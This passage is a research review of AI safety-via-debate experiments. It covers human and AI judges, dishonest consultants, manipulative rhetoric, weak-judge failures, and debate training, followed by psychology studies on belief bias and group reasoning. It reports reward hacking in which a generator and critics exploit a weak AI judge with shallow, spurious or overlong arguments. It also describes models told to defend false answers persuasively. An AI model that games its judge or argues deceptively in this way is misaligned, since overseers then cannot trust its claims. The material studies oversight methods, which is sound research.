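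Both trends come from tests with AI judges, so they may not hold for people. Michael and colleagues found differences in the same directions with human judges, but neither was large enough to rule out chance. When skilled human debaters replaced GPT-4, the judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies.

### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied debates about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong views. From 650 candidates, they recruited 34 judges who held mainstream views and 34 sceptics. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles. Many were too specific to judge from a general opinion about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.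 Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds and could cite reference material, and the judge could question them.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies. The net change in consultancies was small because consultants changed many judges' minds in both directions. In 140 sessions, a consultant defending the wrong answer faced a judge who had started with the right one, and 51% of these judges switched. In 83 sessions, a consultant defending the right answer faced a judge who had started with the wrong one, and 75% switched. Consultants defending the right answer were therefore 24 percentage points more successful at persuading judges who initially disagreed with them.

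This advantage did not raise accuracy, because more judges started with the right answer than with the wrong one. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer converted 71 judges, and those arguing for the right answer converted 62. Over all sessions, a consultant helped a false answer about as much as a true one. Acceptance of the true answer rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for it, and acceptance of the false answer rose from 39% to 63% when the consultant argued for that. The gap between the two acceptance rates was 23 points before the consultants argued and 21 points afterwards.

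Consultants arguing for the wrong answer changed the minds of 61% of the mainstream judges who had started with the right answer, compared with 39% of the sceptics who had. But when Rahman and colleagues compared the two groups' overall accuracy in consultancies, the difference could have been chance (p = .11), so sceptics may not be harder to fool. After debates, the two groups were about equally accurate, at 71.1% and 69.0%.

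In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which most people have only a vague opinion, such as nuclear fusion, supersonic aircraft and molecules that mirror those found in nature. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued in turns of up to 100 words, without verified quotations, and the judges were not supposed to look anything up. One debate was about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The honest debater cited Concorde and the 1973 ban on supersonic flights over the United States. The other said that no reliable supersonic aircraft existed and argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who had never heard of Concorde would have to rely on which debater sounded more believable.

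The five experiments produced 507 human judgements, 92 of them from people who judged a debate alone and then answered the question it was about. These are the judges compared with Claude Sonnet 4 earlier, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). In the consultancy group, the accuracy of 80 people fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100, a larger rise than after debates. The gap between the final scores, 53 right out of 92 and 39 out of 80, could be due to chance. The changes of mind are better evidence of a difference between the two formats. After debates, 19 people moved from the false answer to the true one and four moved the other way, compared with 16 and 18 after consultancies.

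The published figures also show how often each procedure corrected judges who were wrong and misled judges who were right.

| Judges and procedure | Wrong at first, right afterwards | Right at first, wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream judges, debate | 43% | 13% |
| COVID-19, mainstream judges, consultancy | 42% | 36% |
| Science and technology, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

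Debate corrected mistaken judges no more often than consultancy did, even though half of the consultants were arguing for the false answer. It was far better at keeping judges who were already right from changing their minds. A plausible reason is that a second advocate gives the judge grounds for doubting the first, whichever of them is honest. That doubt protects a true belief from a dishonest advocate, but it also gives a mistaken judge a reason to keep the wrong answer. The COVID-19 sceptics did not fit this pattern, as they changed their answers in much the same way under both procedures.

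Judges may do better in groups. Carro and colleagues combined the votes of sets of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Live discussion did not improve accuracy, as six of the 127 people who discussed a debate in small groups moved to the true answer and seven away from it.

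Carro and colleagues also report signs that wrong positions can be more persuasive than right ones, but these signs come from panels of AI judges. When every judge on a panel was the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than an incorrect one. On panels that mixed different models, they gave up an incorrect answer more often.

### Rhetoric and tempting suspects

A debater can also try to win by exploiting how people read arguments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four short detective stories. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, one debater used a manipulative style, such as being long-winded, using jargon, reasoning fallaciously or repeatedly returning to its opening account of the case. Each of 369 people read one debate,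 but not the story, and said which suspect they thought was guilty.

The manipulation made human judges 8.6 percentage points more likely to choose the side that used it (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically significant alone. Liu and colleagues had first tested each manipulated debate on six AI judges and kept it only if at least one moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Manipulation that had not been selected this way might have a smaller effect.

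The effect also differed between first and second speakers. Judges chose the first speaker's suspect 71% of the time in debates without manipulation, 67% when the first speaker used a trick, and 50% when the second speaker did. The observed benefit therefore went entirely to second speakers, although only 72 people judged the debates without manipulation.

Liu and colleagues report a larger effect of speaking order. Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. But the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, so the gap may only mean that the first two stories were easier. The stories did differ in difficulty, with accuracy among judges who explained their verdicts ranging from 29% in one story to 72% in another. Running each story in both orders would separate the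 two explanations.

The judges hardly did better than chance, which is more striking than either effect. About 52% of their 369 verdicts were correct, a truth advantage of 3 points. Nobody judged the cases without a debate, so the experiment does not show whether the arguments raised accuracy, lowered it or had no effect.

The false answers were unusually tempting because the innocent suspect in each case was the one earlier readers had most often thought guilty. The rules may also have disadvantaged the honest debater. Each debater opened with facts that favoured its own case, and neither could introduce new evidence in the final rebuttal. A debater who noticed a misleading omission at that point could reinterpret what the judge had already heard, but could not supply the missing fact.

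A story about a stolen necklace shows how well true statements can mislead judges. The thief, Fiona Duncan, wore pointed heels of a kind that left dents in the thick carpet. An innocent guest, Colonel Barrow, wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Both details are in the story, so the judges had to decide which one mattered. Of the 34 judges who relied on physical evidence such as the dents, 29 named the right person. Of the 16 who gave other reasons, only four did, and many of those 16 had reasoned that the colonel could have hidden the necklace in his pockets.

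Spotting the manipulation helped judges only a little. About 30% of those who saw a manipulated debate could say afterwards which side had used the tactic. Of these, 48% had chosen that side, compared with 63% of the other judges. But they were no better than the others at naming the culprit in the case. The side arguing for the truth can also use a manipulative tactic, so a judge who distrusts whichever side used it will sometimes reject the correct answer.

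### When the adviser is usually right

In most of these experiments, half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer by design. People who use an AI model usually expect it to be right more than half the time, and they know which answer it favours. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested judges in that position on questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

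In the first of two studies, 192 people each answered one question in each of four subjects. For each question, they answered, talked with an AI model and then answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time, and its own answer was right on three of the four questions. Half of the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each possible answer, which amounts to a single-turn debate.

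People who also read the two arguments were right 73% of the time, against 69% for people who only talked with the model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants had been right 55% of the time before the conversation, so the model had helped them, but they would have scored 75% by simply accepting its answers. The two arguments did seem to help on questions the model got wrong, where people who had read them were clearly more accurate. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main result.

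In the second study, people saw no opposing arguments but were free to check an AI's answers. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each one they read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4. Participants scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. Research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, including in a later group who earned $15 for every correct answer.

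Ten other people did the research without seeing an AI answer. They also averaged 73%, and two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen one. Ten people are too few to show that the AI's answer was useless, but the result suggests that being able to check a claim is of limited value to someone who starts out looking for confirmation.

### Where the results conflict

The truth advantages below are calculated from the published figures, assuming that half of the consultants argued for each answer where the exact split is unknown. The studies by Recchia and colleagues are excluded because their adviser was right three times in four.

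| Questions and debaters | What the judge had to go on | Accuracy before any argument | Truth advantage, one advocate | Truth advantage, two advocates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories, people | Verified quotations | About 50% | 48 | 68 |
| Hidden stories, GPT-4 | Verified quotations | About 50% | 60 | 56 |
| Hidden stories, GPT-4-Turbo | Verified quotations | 60% | 56 | 76 |
| COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o | Cited sources | 61–63% | 21 | 40 |
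| Science and technology, Claude Opus 4.5 | The debaters' word | 41% (debate), 51% (consultancy) | −3 | 15 |
| Detective stories, AI models | Facts chosen by each side | Not measured | Not tested | 3 |

Judges chose the true answer most often when they could rely on the quotations and the opponent had the complete text. The theory of checkable steps predicts this, but the table is weak support for it because the experiments differed in many other ways. The story judges were students, researchers or people who had passed a test, and they spent longer on the task than someone who reads one short debate online. The final figures also partly reflect what judges knew beforehand. Debate raised accuracy more for the judges of science and technology (16 points) than for the judges of COVID-19 claims (7 points), although the COVID-19 judges had sources to consult.

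The early failures are harder to explain. Parrish and colleagues used the same collection of questions as the two later successes, so the subject cannot be the reason. The shortness of their debates may be part of the reason, since a quarter of the wrong verdicts in the debates run by Michael and colleagues came from judges who had stopped after one round. But in the debates run by Khan and colleagues, judges reached 88% accuracy with only three rounds. The studies also made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues tested whether judges did better with arguments than without them, while Michael and colleagues tested whether judges did better with two opposing advocates than with one who might be lying. A debate can pass the second test without passing the first if it misleads judges, but less than a single dishonest advocate would.

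Recchia and colleagues used a stricter test than either, asking whether judges do better with a debate than with an adviser that picks its own side and is usually right. They knew of no published experiment in which human judges had done better with a debate when the adviser was a modern AI model. Their own attempt gave each side one turn and used an older model, so a longer debate between stronger models might still succeed.

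Results also seem to conflict on what happens when debaters become more skilful. In the tournament run by Khan and colleagues, greater skill helped the honest side more. Liu and colleagues found that some rhetorical skills help whichever side uses them. Both findings can be right, because they involve different skills. Choosing the most persuasive of sixteen arguments about a story probably means choosing the one with the best quotation, and the honest side usually has better quotations. Jargon and length are equally available to both sides. If training rewards debaters for winning, its effect on how often the truth wins will depend on which of these skills wins more verdicts, but neither experiment trained its debaters.

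### Which domains these experiments cover

Medicine is the best covered of the six domains, through the COVID-19 claims and the medical questions in Recchia and colleagues' two studies. Law is covered only by their questions on contracts and evidence. Their main results pool all the subjects, so they do not show whether a false answer was easier to defend in law than in medicine. The detective stories resemble a criminal trial in that the judge must work out who did something from evidence selected by two opponents, but mock juries are a closer match because the stories have no witnesses and no burden of proof.

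None of these experiments asked people to judge a debate about a mathematical proof, a formal argument, a historical controversy or a question of ethics or taste. The debates about hidden stories were somewhat like historical ones, since the judge had to infer motives and events from extracts that someone else chose. But both debaters had the complete story, which contained the answer, while historians who disagree about a motive often have only an incomplete record that doesn't contain it.

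## Debates judged by AI models

An AI judge can read thousands of debates in a day, so researchers can keep the procedure fixed while they change the subject. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, did this with nine sets of questions. They took 128 questions from each set and gave each question one right and one wrong answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, played both debaters and the lone consultant. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro itself and three weaker models.

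Three of the sets tested reading. Only the debaters could see the article, and software verified their quotations from it. Five others covered college exam subjects, graduate-level science, school mathematics, formal logic and common misconceptions, and in these the judge could see everything the debaters could. The ninth set combined text with images, which the judge could also see.

Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancies on all nine sets, but consultancy is a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also had each judge answer alone. The table compares debate with this stricter baseline on the eight sets without images.

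| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Everything visible to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = .037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = .1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (also the debater) | Better | Worse |

In the last row, the judge and debaters were the same model, so they could differ in information but not in capability. Debate helped when the debaters had read something that the judge had not, and did harm otherwise. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, judging more capable debaters, gained little or nothing from debate when they could see everything the debaters saw. On the image questions, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no clear difference (p = .11).

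Much of the benefit of debate on hidden texts therefore seems to come from giving the judge evidence. One reading question was whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct. Both debaters quoted the article's statement that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct. The dishonest debater argued that this made the cystic duct and the common bile duct a single structure, but a judge who knew no anatomy could see from the quotation that they were separate. Judges did better still when they read the whole article.

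Every debater that Kenton and colleagues tested won more often when defending the right answer, and the advantage tended to be larger when the judge could see everything. These results could arise even if debate adds little, because a judge who can nearly work out the answer alone will favour the right side whatever the debaters say.

The advantage almost disappeared when a single consultant chose which answer to defend. It chose correctly on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions, but judges were about as likely to believe it when it was wrong as when it was right. Adding an opponent led judges to reject more of the wrong choices, but also some of the right ones. A consultant that is sincerely mistaken may be harder to catch than one told to defend a false answer, although the questions it gets wrong are probably harder for the judge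 too.

### Judges that do not check

An AI judge can accept a false conclusion in formal logic even when a competent opponent should be able to refute it. Kenton and colleagues used logic questions that gave premises in plain English, such as "Fae is a cat", and asked whether another statement followed. They created the wrong answer by swapping "is" and "is not" throughout the correct reasoning. They then read 12 logic debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge had made its own logical mistake, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument.

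The 12 wrong verdicts examined on common misconceptions had more varied causes. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had picked the reading that suited its answer. Questions in everyday language leave room for this tactic, whereas the logic problems had fixed premises and a fixed question. Only one of the 12 came from a logical mistake by the judge.

Elasky and colleagues looked for conditions under which a judge does use good criticism. They used 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule and produce the correct grid. A model called the proposer wrote a solution and defended it, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In debates, before the judge decided, a second copy of the proposer model acted as critic and said whether it agreed with the solution. Consultancies had no critic. Judges were scored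 on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge could not do well by approving everything.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in score with a critic | Judge worked through the solution (consultancy, debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
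| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |

The last column covers only correct verdicts. The first Qwen pairing gained just 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, so three pairings showed reliable gains of about 7 to 16 points, and the other two showed no reliable gain.

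Judges did not always benefit from debaters who were better at the task. The larger Qwen and gpt-oss debaters each outperformed their judges by about nine points, but only the Qwen judge benefited. Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checks the criticism instead of just summarising it. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge also checked less once the critic had spoken.

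A good criticism gave the judge something small to test, such as an input on which the program would fail. On the three successful pairings, criticism reduced the share of wrong solutions that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed how many correct ones they rejected. Adding a second consultant did not match this improvement on the code pairings where Elasky and colleagues tried it, so the benefit did not come simply from hearing more argument.

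There were only five pairings, and both parts of the condition failed on the same two, so the data cannot show how much each part matters. The critic was also free to agree with the proposer. The experiments therefore measure how well judges catch honest mistakes, and are weaker evidence of how well judges handle an opponent that tries to mislead them.

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. On the successful pairings, the verdict was the same with and without the later rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues also found no significant effect from cutting debates from three rounds to one. Neither experiment shows much sign that later rounds narrow the dispute, which the theory of debate expects them to do.

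Judges do much worse when the subject is too difficult for them. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 620 cases in which two strong models disagreed on an expert-level exam question and exactly one was right. Much weaker judges answered 19.6% correctly alone and 49.2% after the two strong models had debated, while picking one of the two models' answers at random would be expected to give 50%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sources of questions, accuracy after debate averaged 38%.

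Judges scored 57.0% when each expert made its case without seeing the other's, so the exchange seems to have lowered scores on average. They scored 62.1% when the experts worked together and could change their minds. The experts then nearly always agreed and the judge nearly always accepted their shared answer, so the judge contributed very little. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest, and the method gives a weak judge no independent protection if they are not. Even 62.1% was slightly below the 64.6% that a judge would have scored by always trusting the better expert in each pair.

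### Training models to win debates

So far the debaters had only followed instructions. A model trained through debate would have thousands of chances to learn which arguments persuade the judge, whether or not they are good.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an early study, used the hidden-story questions. Training raised a debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. It also made debaters more persuasive to a different judge, GPT-4o, which suggests that they had learned more than the first judge's quirks. Consultants trained in the same way became repetitive, and their methods carried over less well to GPT-4o.

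Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, turned to mathematics, where the judge could see everything. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model learns from another model's ratings. Reward hacking means learning to earn high ratings without doing the task better. A generator model attempted competition-style problems, and a weaker judge model, which did not change during training, decided whether the final answers were right. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

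When the generator trained without an opponent, the judge's approval kept rising but the generator's accuracy eventually fell. The generator had learned to exploit weaknesses in the judge, whose written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Kenton and colleagues then added a critic that was rewarded for lowering the judge's approval of the solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and did not collapse afterwards. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers.

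Critics can exploit a judge too. In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words restored the balance, but it leaves an honest critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will, by default, teach models to exploit the judge. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and others in which the generator became more accurate while its critic learned to win with spurious objections.

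When Kenton and colleagues told the generator to give wrong answers to mathematics problems, it did so at first, but with training its accuracy soon rose to about the usual peak. They suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. Accuracy rose even without a critic, although the generator then went on to exploit the judge.

When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, the critic began reporting errors that did not exist, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the generator reply largely made up for the weaker judge. The reply had not helped with the normal judge, so extra rounds may matter mainly when a judge cannot solve the problem alone.

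In ordinary debate training, the critic only has to argue that a solution is wrong. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for convincing the judge of the true verdict, which meant defending correct solutions as well as refuting incorrect ones. The critic was slow to learn how to convince the judge, even though the same model quickly became good at classifying solutions when it acted as the judge itself.

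Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade, or its verdicts too erratic, to learn from. They also argue that convincing a judge of the right solution after a flawed derivation is much harder than pointing out a mistake or exploiting a blind spot. The scoring also made the task harder, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and a faulty derivation can still end in the right answer. A judge that accepts that a step is wrong must therefore solve the problem again to reach a verdict. The theory of debate assumes that finding one bad step is enough to decide the debate, which is true when the judge is assessing a proof but not when it is assessing only the final answer.

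### Accuracy by subject

Few studies report an AI judge's accuracy subject by subject. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges on 64,824 verdicts in each setting. The judge saw a question, a student model's solution and the correct answer, and had to say whether the solution was right. No one argued for a falsehood, so the test measures how reliably judges check a solution against a known answer.

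Phi-4, the most accurate judge, was right on 98% of school mathematics solutions, 92% of competition mathematics and 88% of science exam questions. It scored 86% on common misconceptions and 80% on choosing a sensible ending for a description of an everyday scene. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low score on everyday scenes to the need for common sense. But six judges from two model families all scored between 79.2% and 79.7% on those scenes when allowed to reason at length. Such similar scores may mean that the automatic marking was wrong or debatable on many of the items where the judges lost marks.

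The ranking of subjects by accuracy also depended on the judge. Phi-4 scored higher on working out what a pronoun refers to (94%) than on competition mathematics. When it had to answer in one word, Qwen2.5-7B scored 98% on school mathematics and 55% on the everyday scenes. Instructions to be lenient lowered one weaker judge's overall accuracy by ten points but barely affected the strongest judges. When Laddha and colleagues had three judges discuss their verdicts, the group did worse than its best member, apparently because a confident wrong judge could persuade the others to abandon the right verdict.

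In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) tested models on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the true answer neutrally, another argued for a false one as forcefully and emotionally as it could, and a third chose between them without any rebuttals from either side. All five models, which had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, sometimes chose the false answer, often with high confidence.

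Agarwal and Khanna measured this by dividing the judge's total confidence in its wrong verdicts by its total confidence in all verdicts. A judge that is wrong twice at 0.9 confidence and right eight times at 0.5 scores 1.8/5.8, or 31%, although only 20% of its verdicts are wrong. Scores were generally lowest when each side had about 90 to 120 words. They were among the worst on questions about science and easily confused names, though some categories contained few questions. One question asked for a founding club of Spain's football league that plays in white and black and whose name begins with "Real". The answer is Real Union, but the false side could say Real Madrid, and a judge that did not know the answer had no way to rule that out.

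The experiment shows that a forceful falsehood can beat a plain statement of the truth, but it doesn't measure the truth advantage, because the two advocates had different instructions. The judges also never answered without hearing the advocates, so some of their errors may come from misconceptions they already held.

### Human judges and reluctant liars

AI models are often poor substitutes for human judges because they can already answer too many of the questions correctly without a debate. Carro and colleagues had AI models judge debates on the same science and technology topics they had given to human judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% (p = .044), but Claude Sonnet 4 and most other models showed no gain comparable to that of the human judges. A judge that starts at 85% has little room to improve and many correct answers that a misleading argument could change.

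A model asked to play a less informed person still has its own knowledge. Rahman and colleagues had AI judges imitate the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of particular people. After debates, the AI judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people they imitated. An AI judge may also miss the same errors as a debater built in a similar way, or favour its style. In the nine-task experiments, Kenton and colleagues suspected that Gemini judges favoured arguments from Gemini models.

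People and AI models both tend to judge better after a debate than after a consultancy. However, an AI judge's accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate people would be. If an AI judge is right 90% of the time in some subject, people would not necessarily resist falsehoods equally well there.

Another problem is that companies train most of the models used as debaters to be honest. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue a consistent position, partly because truthful models might otherwise converge on the same one. In the training experiments of Kenton and colleagues, a model told to mislead the judge sometimes revealed its instructions with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

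Models' reluctance to defend false answers inflates the truth advantage, and in 2024 Kenton and colleagues suggested repeating their experiments with models that had no honesty training. Rewarding models for winning removes some of this reluctance. The critic in the mathematics experiments was told to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it hardly ever did.

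## Experiments on logic and group problem-solving

An argument can be invalid even though its conclusion is true. For example, one argument starts from the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and concludes that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, since alcohol is addictive, but it does not follow from the premises. If the only products in the world were an expensive, addictive cigarette and a cheap, non-addictive one, both premises would be true, but the conclusion would be false because the only addictive product would be a cigarette.

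An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every situation where all its premises are true, so a single counterexample proves it invalid. For an argument this simple, we can search for one mechanically. Anything either is or isn't addictive, is or isn't inexpensive, and is or isn't a cigarette, so there are eight possible kinds of thing. Whether the premises and conclusion are true depends only on which of these kinds exist, which leaves 2^8 = 256 situations to check. More expressive logics allow infinitely many situations, and in 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can decide the validity of every argument in the logic that mathematicians normally use. But checking a written proof step by step is still mechanical, even in that logic.

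### Belief bias

In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave students arguments of this kind, usually inside a short passage about current affairs. The students had to say whether the conclusion necessarily followed if everything in the passage was true. The table gives the percentage who said yes.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Invalid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, unbelievable |
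|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (24 students) | 92% | 92% | 46% | 8% |
| Second (64 students) | 86% | 66% | 62% | 13% |
| Third (32 students) | 91% | 67% | 53% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions exactly as often as valid ones. In the other two, they accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, by 20 and 24 percentage points when the conclusion was believable and by 49 and 47 points when it was not. The students could tell good arguments from bad ones, but they were much worse at it when they already believed the conclusion.

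Psychologists call this belief bias. Few students accepted an invalid argument for a conclusion they found unbelievable, so an advocate with a bad argument needs a conclusion that the listener already finds plausible. The bias also leads people to reject good arguments for surprising conclusions, as 38% to 54% of the students did.

Evans and colleagues also recorded the students' explanations. In the second experiment, 24 of the 29 students who accepted a valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises, compared with one of the 19 who rejected it. In the third experiment, each student judged two such arguments, and accepting one barely predicted whether the student would accept the other, so these results do not show that some people are logical and others are not.

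### What the bias measures

Later studies, including *Necessity, possibility and belief* (2001), have found the effect again, but psychologists disagree about its cause. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. One is selective scrutiny, in which people check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. The other is misinterpreted necessity, in which people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow from the premises. The premises about cigarettes do not contradict the conclusion, and some people may think that is enough for the conclusion to follow.

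The two explanations have different consequences for a critic. If people have not checked, pointing out the gap should be enough. If they misunderstand what "follows" means, they may not see why a counterexample matters.

The evidence does not clearly favour either explanation. In their third experiment, Evans and colleagues changed the instructions to put more stress on logical necessity. Students then accepted invalid arguments 61 percentage points more often when the conclusion was believable, and valid arguments 38 points more often. The 23-point gap between these effects was somewhat smaller than in the first two experiments (38 and 29 points) and could have been due to chance (p = .067). A smaller gap fits misinterpreted necessity, although two-thirds of the students still accepted the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. The materials may also have contributed, since other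 students had rated the "unbelievable" statements as only mildly unbelievable.

Reaction times are evidence against a simple version of selective scrutiny, in which people accept believable conclusions on sight. If they did, they should not slow down when a believable conclusion is invalid. But Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, found that 157 people were slower and less accurate when logic and belief conflicted. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* uses how long people look at each part of a problem to argue that they process logic and belief in parallel, notice the conflict and then take time to resolve it.

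Some of the effect may come from guessing rather than bad reasoning. A student who cannot tell whether an argument is valid still has to answer, and may say yes because the conclusion sounds right. Acceptance rates alone don't distinguish this guessing from a failure to check the argument.

How well people reason may also depend on which part of an argument they consider first. Lambell, Evans and Handley note in *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task* that, in the 1983 recordings, students who began by talking about the premises reasoned better and were less influenced by belief than those who began with the conclusion. A debate that opens with each side announcing its answer may therefore be a poor format for judges with strong opinions, though none of these experiments involved a debate.

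### When one correct member is enough

These students worked alone, so nobody could point out the gap. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin studied when a group member who has the right answer can get the others to accept it. He placed tasks on a scale from intellective ones, which have a provably correct answer, to judgemental ones, which do not. Finding the area of a circle of radius 5 is intellective, while choosing the best painting in a competition is judgemental, because the judging committee's choice decides which painting wins.

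Laughlin and Alan Ellis called the underlying property demonstrability, and in 1986 they gave four conditions for it. The group must agree on a system of ideas for solving the problem, such as algebra. It must have enough information to solve the problem. Members who cannot find the solution must know enough to recognise it when someone explains it. Members who can find it must have the ability, motivation and time to explain it.

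The hidden coin example from the theory of debate does not meet the condition on information. The AI judges who made their own logical mistakes after an honest debater had identified the flaw seem not to meet the condition on recognising a solution.

In Laughlin's research, groups usually solved a mathematics problem if one member had the correct answer. Word analogies and general-knowledge questions typically required two correct members, since someone who remembers a fact cannot prove it to the others but can be backed up by another member who remembers it. On questions of judgement, the majority usually decided.

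Guessing a rule from examples lies between mathematics and open-ended judgement, because one counterexample can disprove a rule but several rules may fit the same evidence. Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead (1991), in *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, compared four-person groups with sets of four people working separately. The groups matched the second-best individual at finding the correct rule, and the best individual at avoiding rules that the evidence had excluded.

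The largest gains from discussion occur on a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose the cards you must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is E and 7. Many people choose the 4, but nothing on its back could break the rule, whereas a vowel behind the 7 would.

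In a 1998 experiment by Moshman and Geil, 70% to 80% of participants solved the puzzle in small groups, compared with 10% to 20% alone (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014, *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*). At the solo rates, a random group of five would have a 41% to 67% chance of including someone who could solve the puzzle alone. Even if that person always convinced the others, the success rate would have been below 70%, so some groups probably worked out the answer together. Most people do not expect discussion to help this much. *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* (Mercier, Trouche and colleagues) found that even specialists underestimated the benefit.

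### Arguments or confidence

A group might also adopt the right answer because the person who has it sounds the most confident. If so, someone who argued for a wrong answer with the same confidence should be just as persuasive. Trouche and colleagues tested this by giving people written arguments that gave no sign of the writer's confidence.

In one of the puzzles, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. After answering puzzles like this, 42 students read arguments from earlier participants. In 40 cases, a student with a wrong answer read an argument for the right one, and 18 of these led the student to switch. In another 35 cases, a student with the right answer read an argument for a wrong one, and nobody switched.

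In another puzzle, Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say it is impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

Trouche and colleagues also changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which really is impossible to tell. They kept the wording of the argument for "yes", although it was now fallacious. It persuaded only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly, so people were responding to the logic and not just to how clever the argument sounded.

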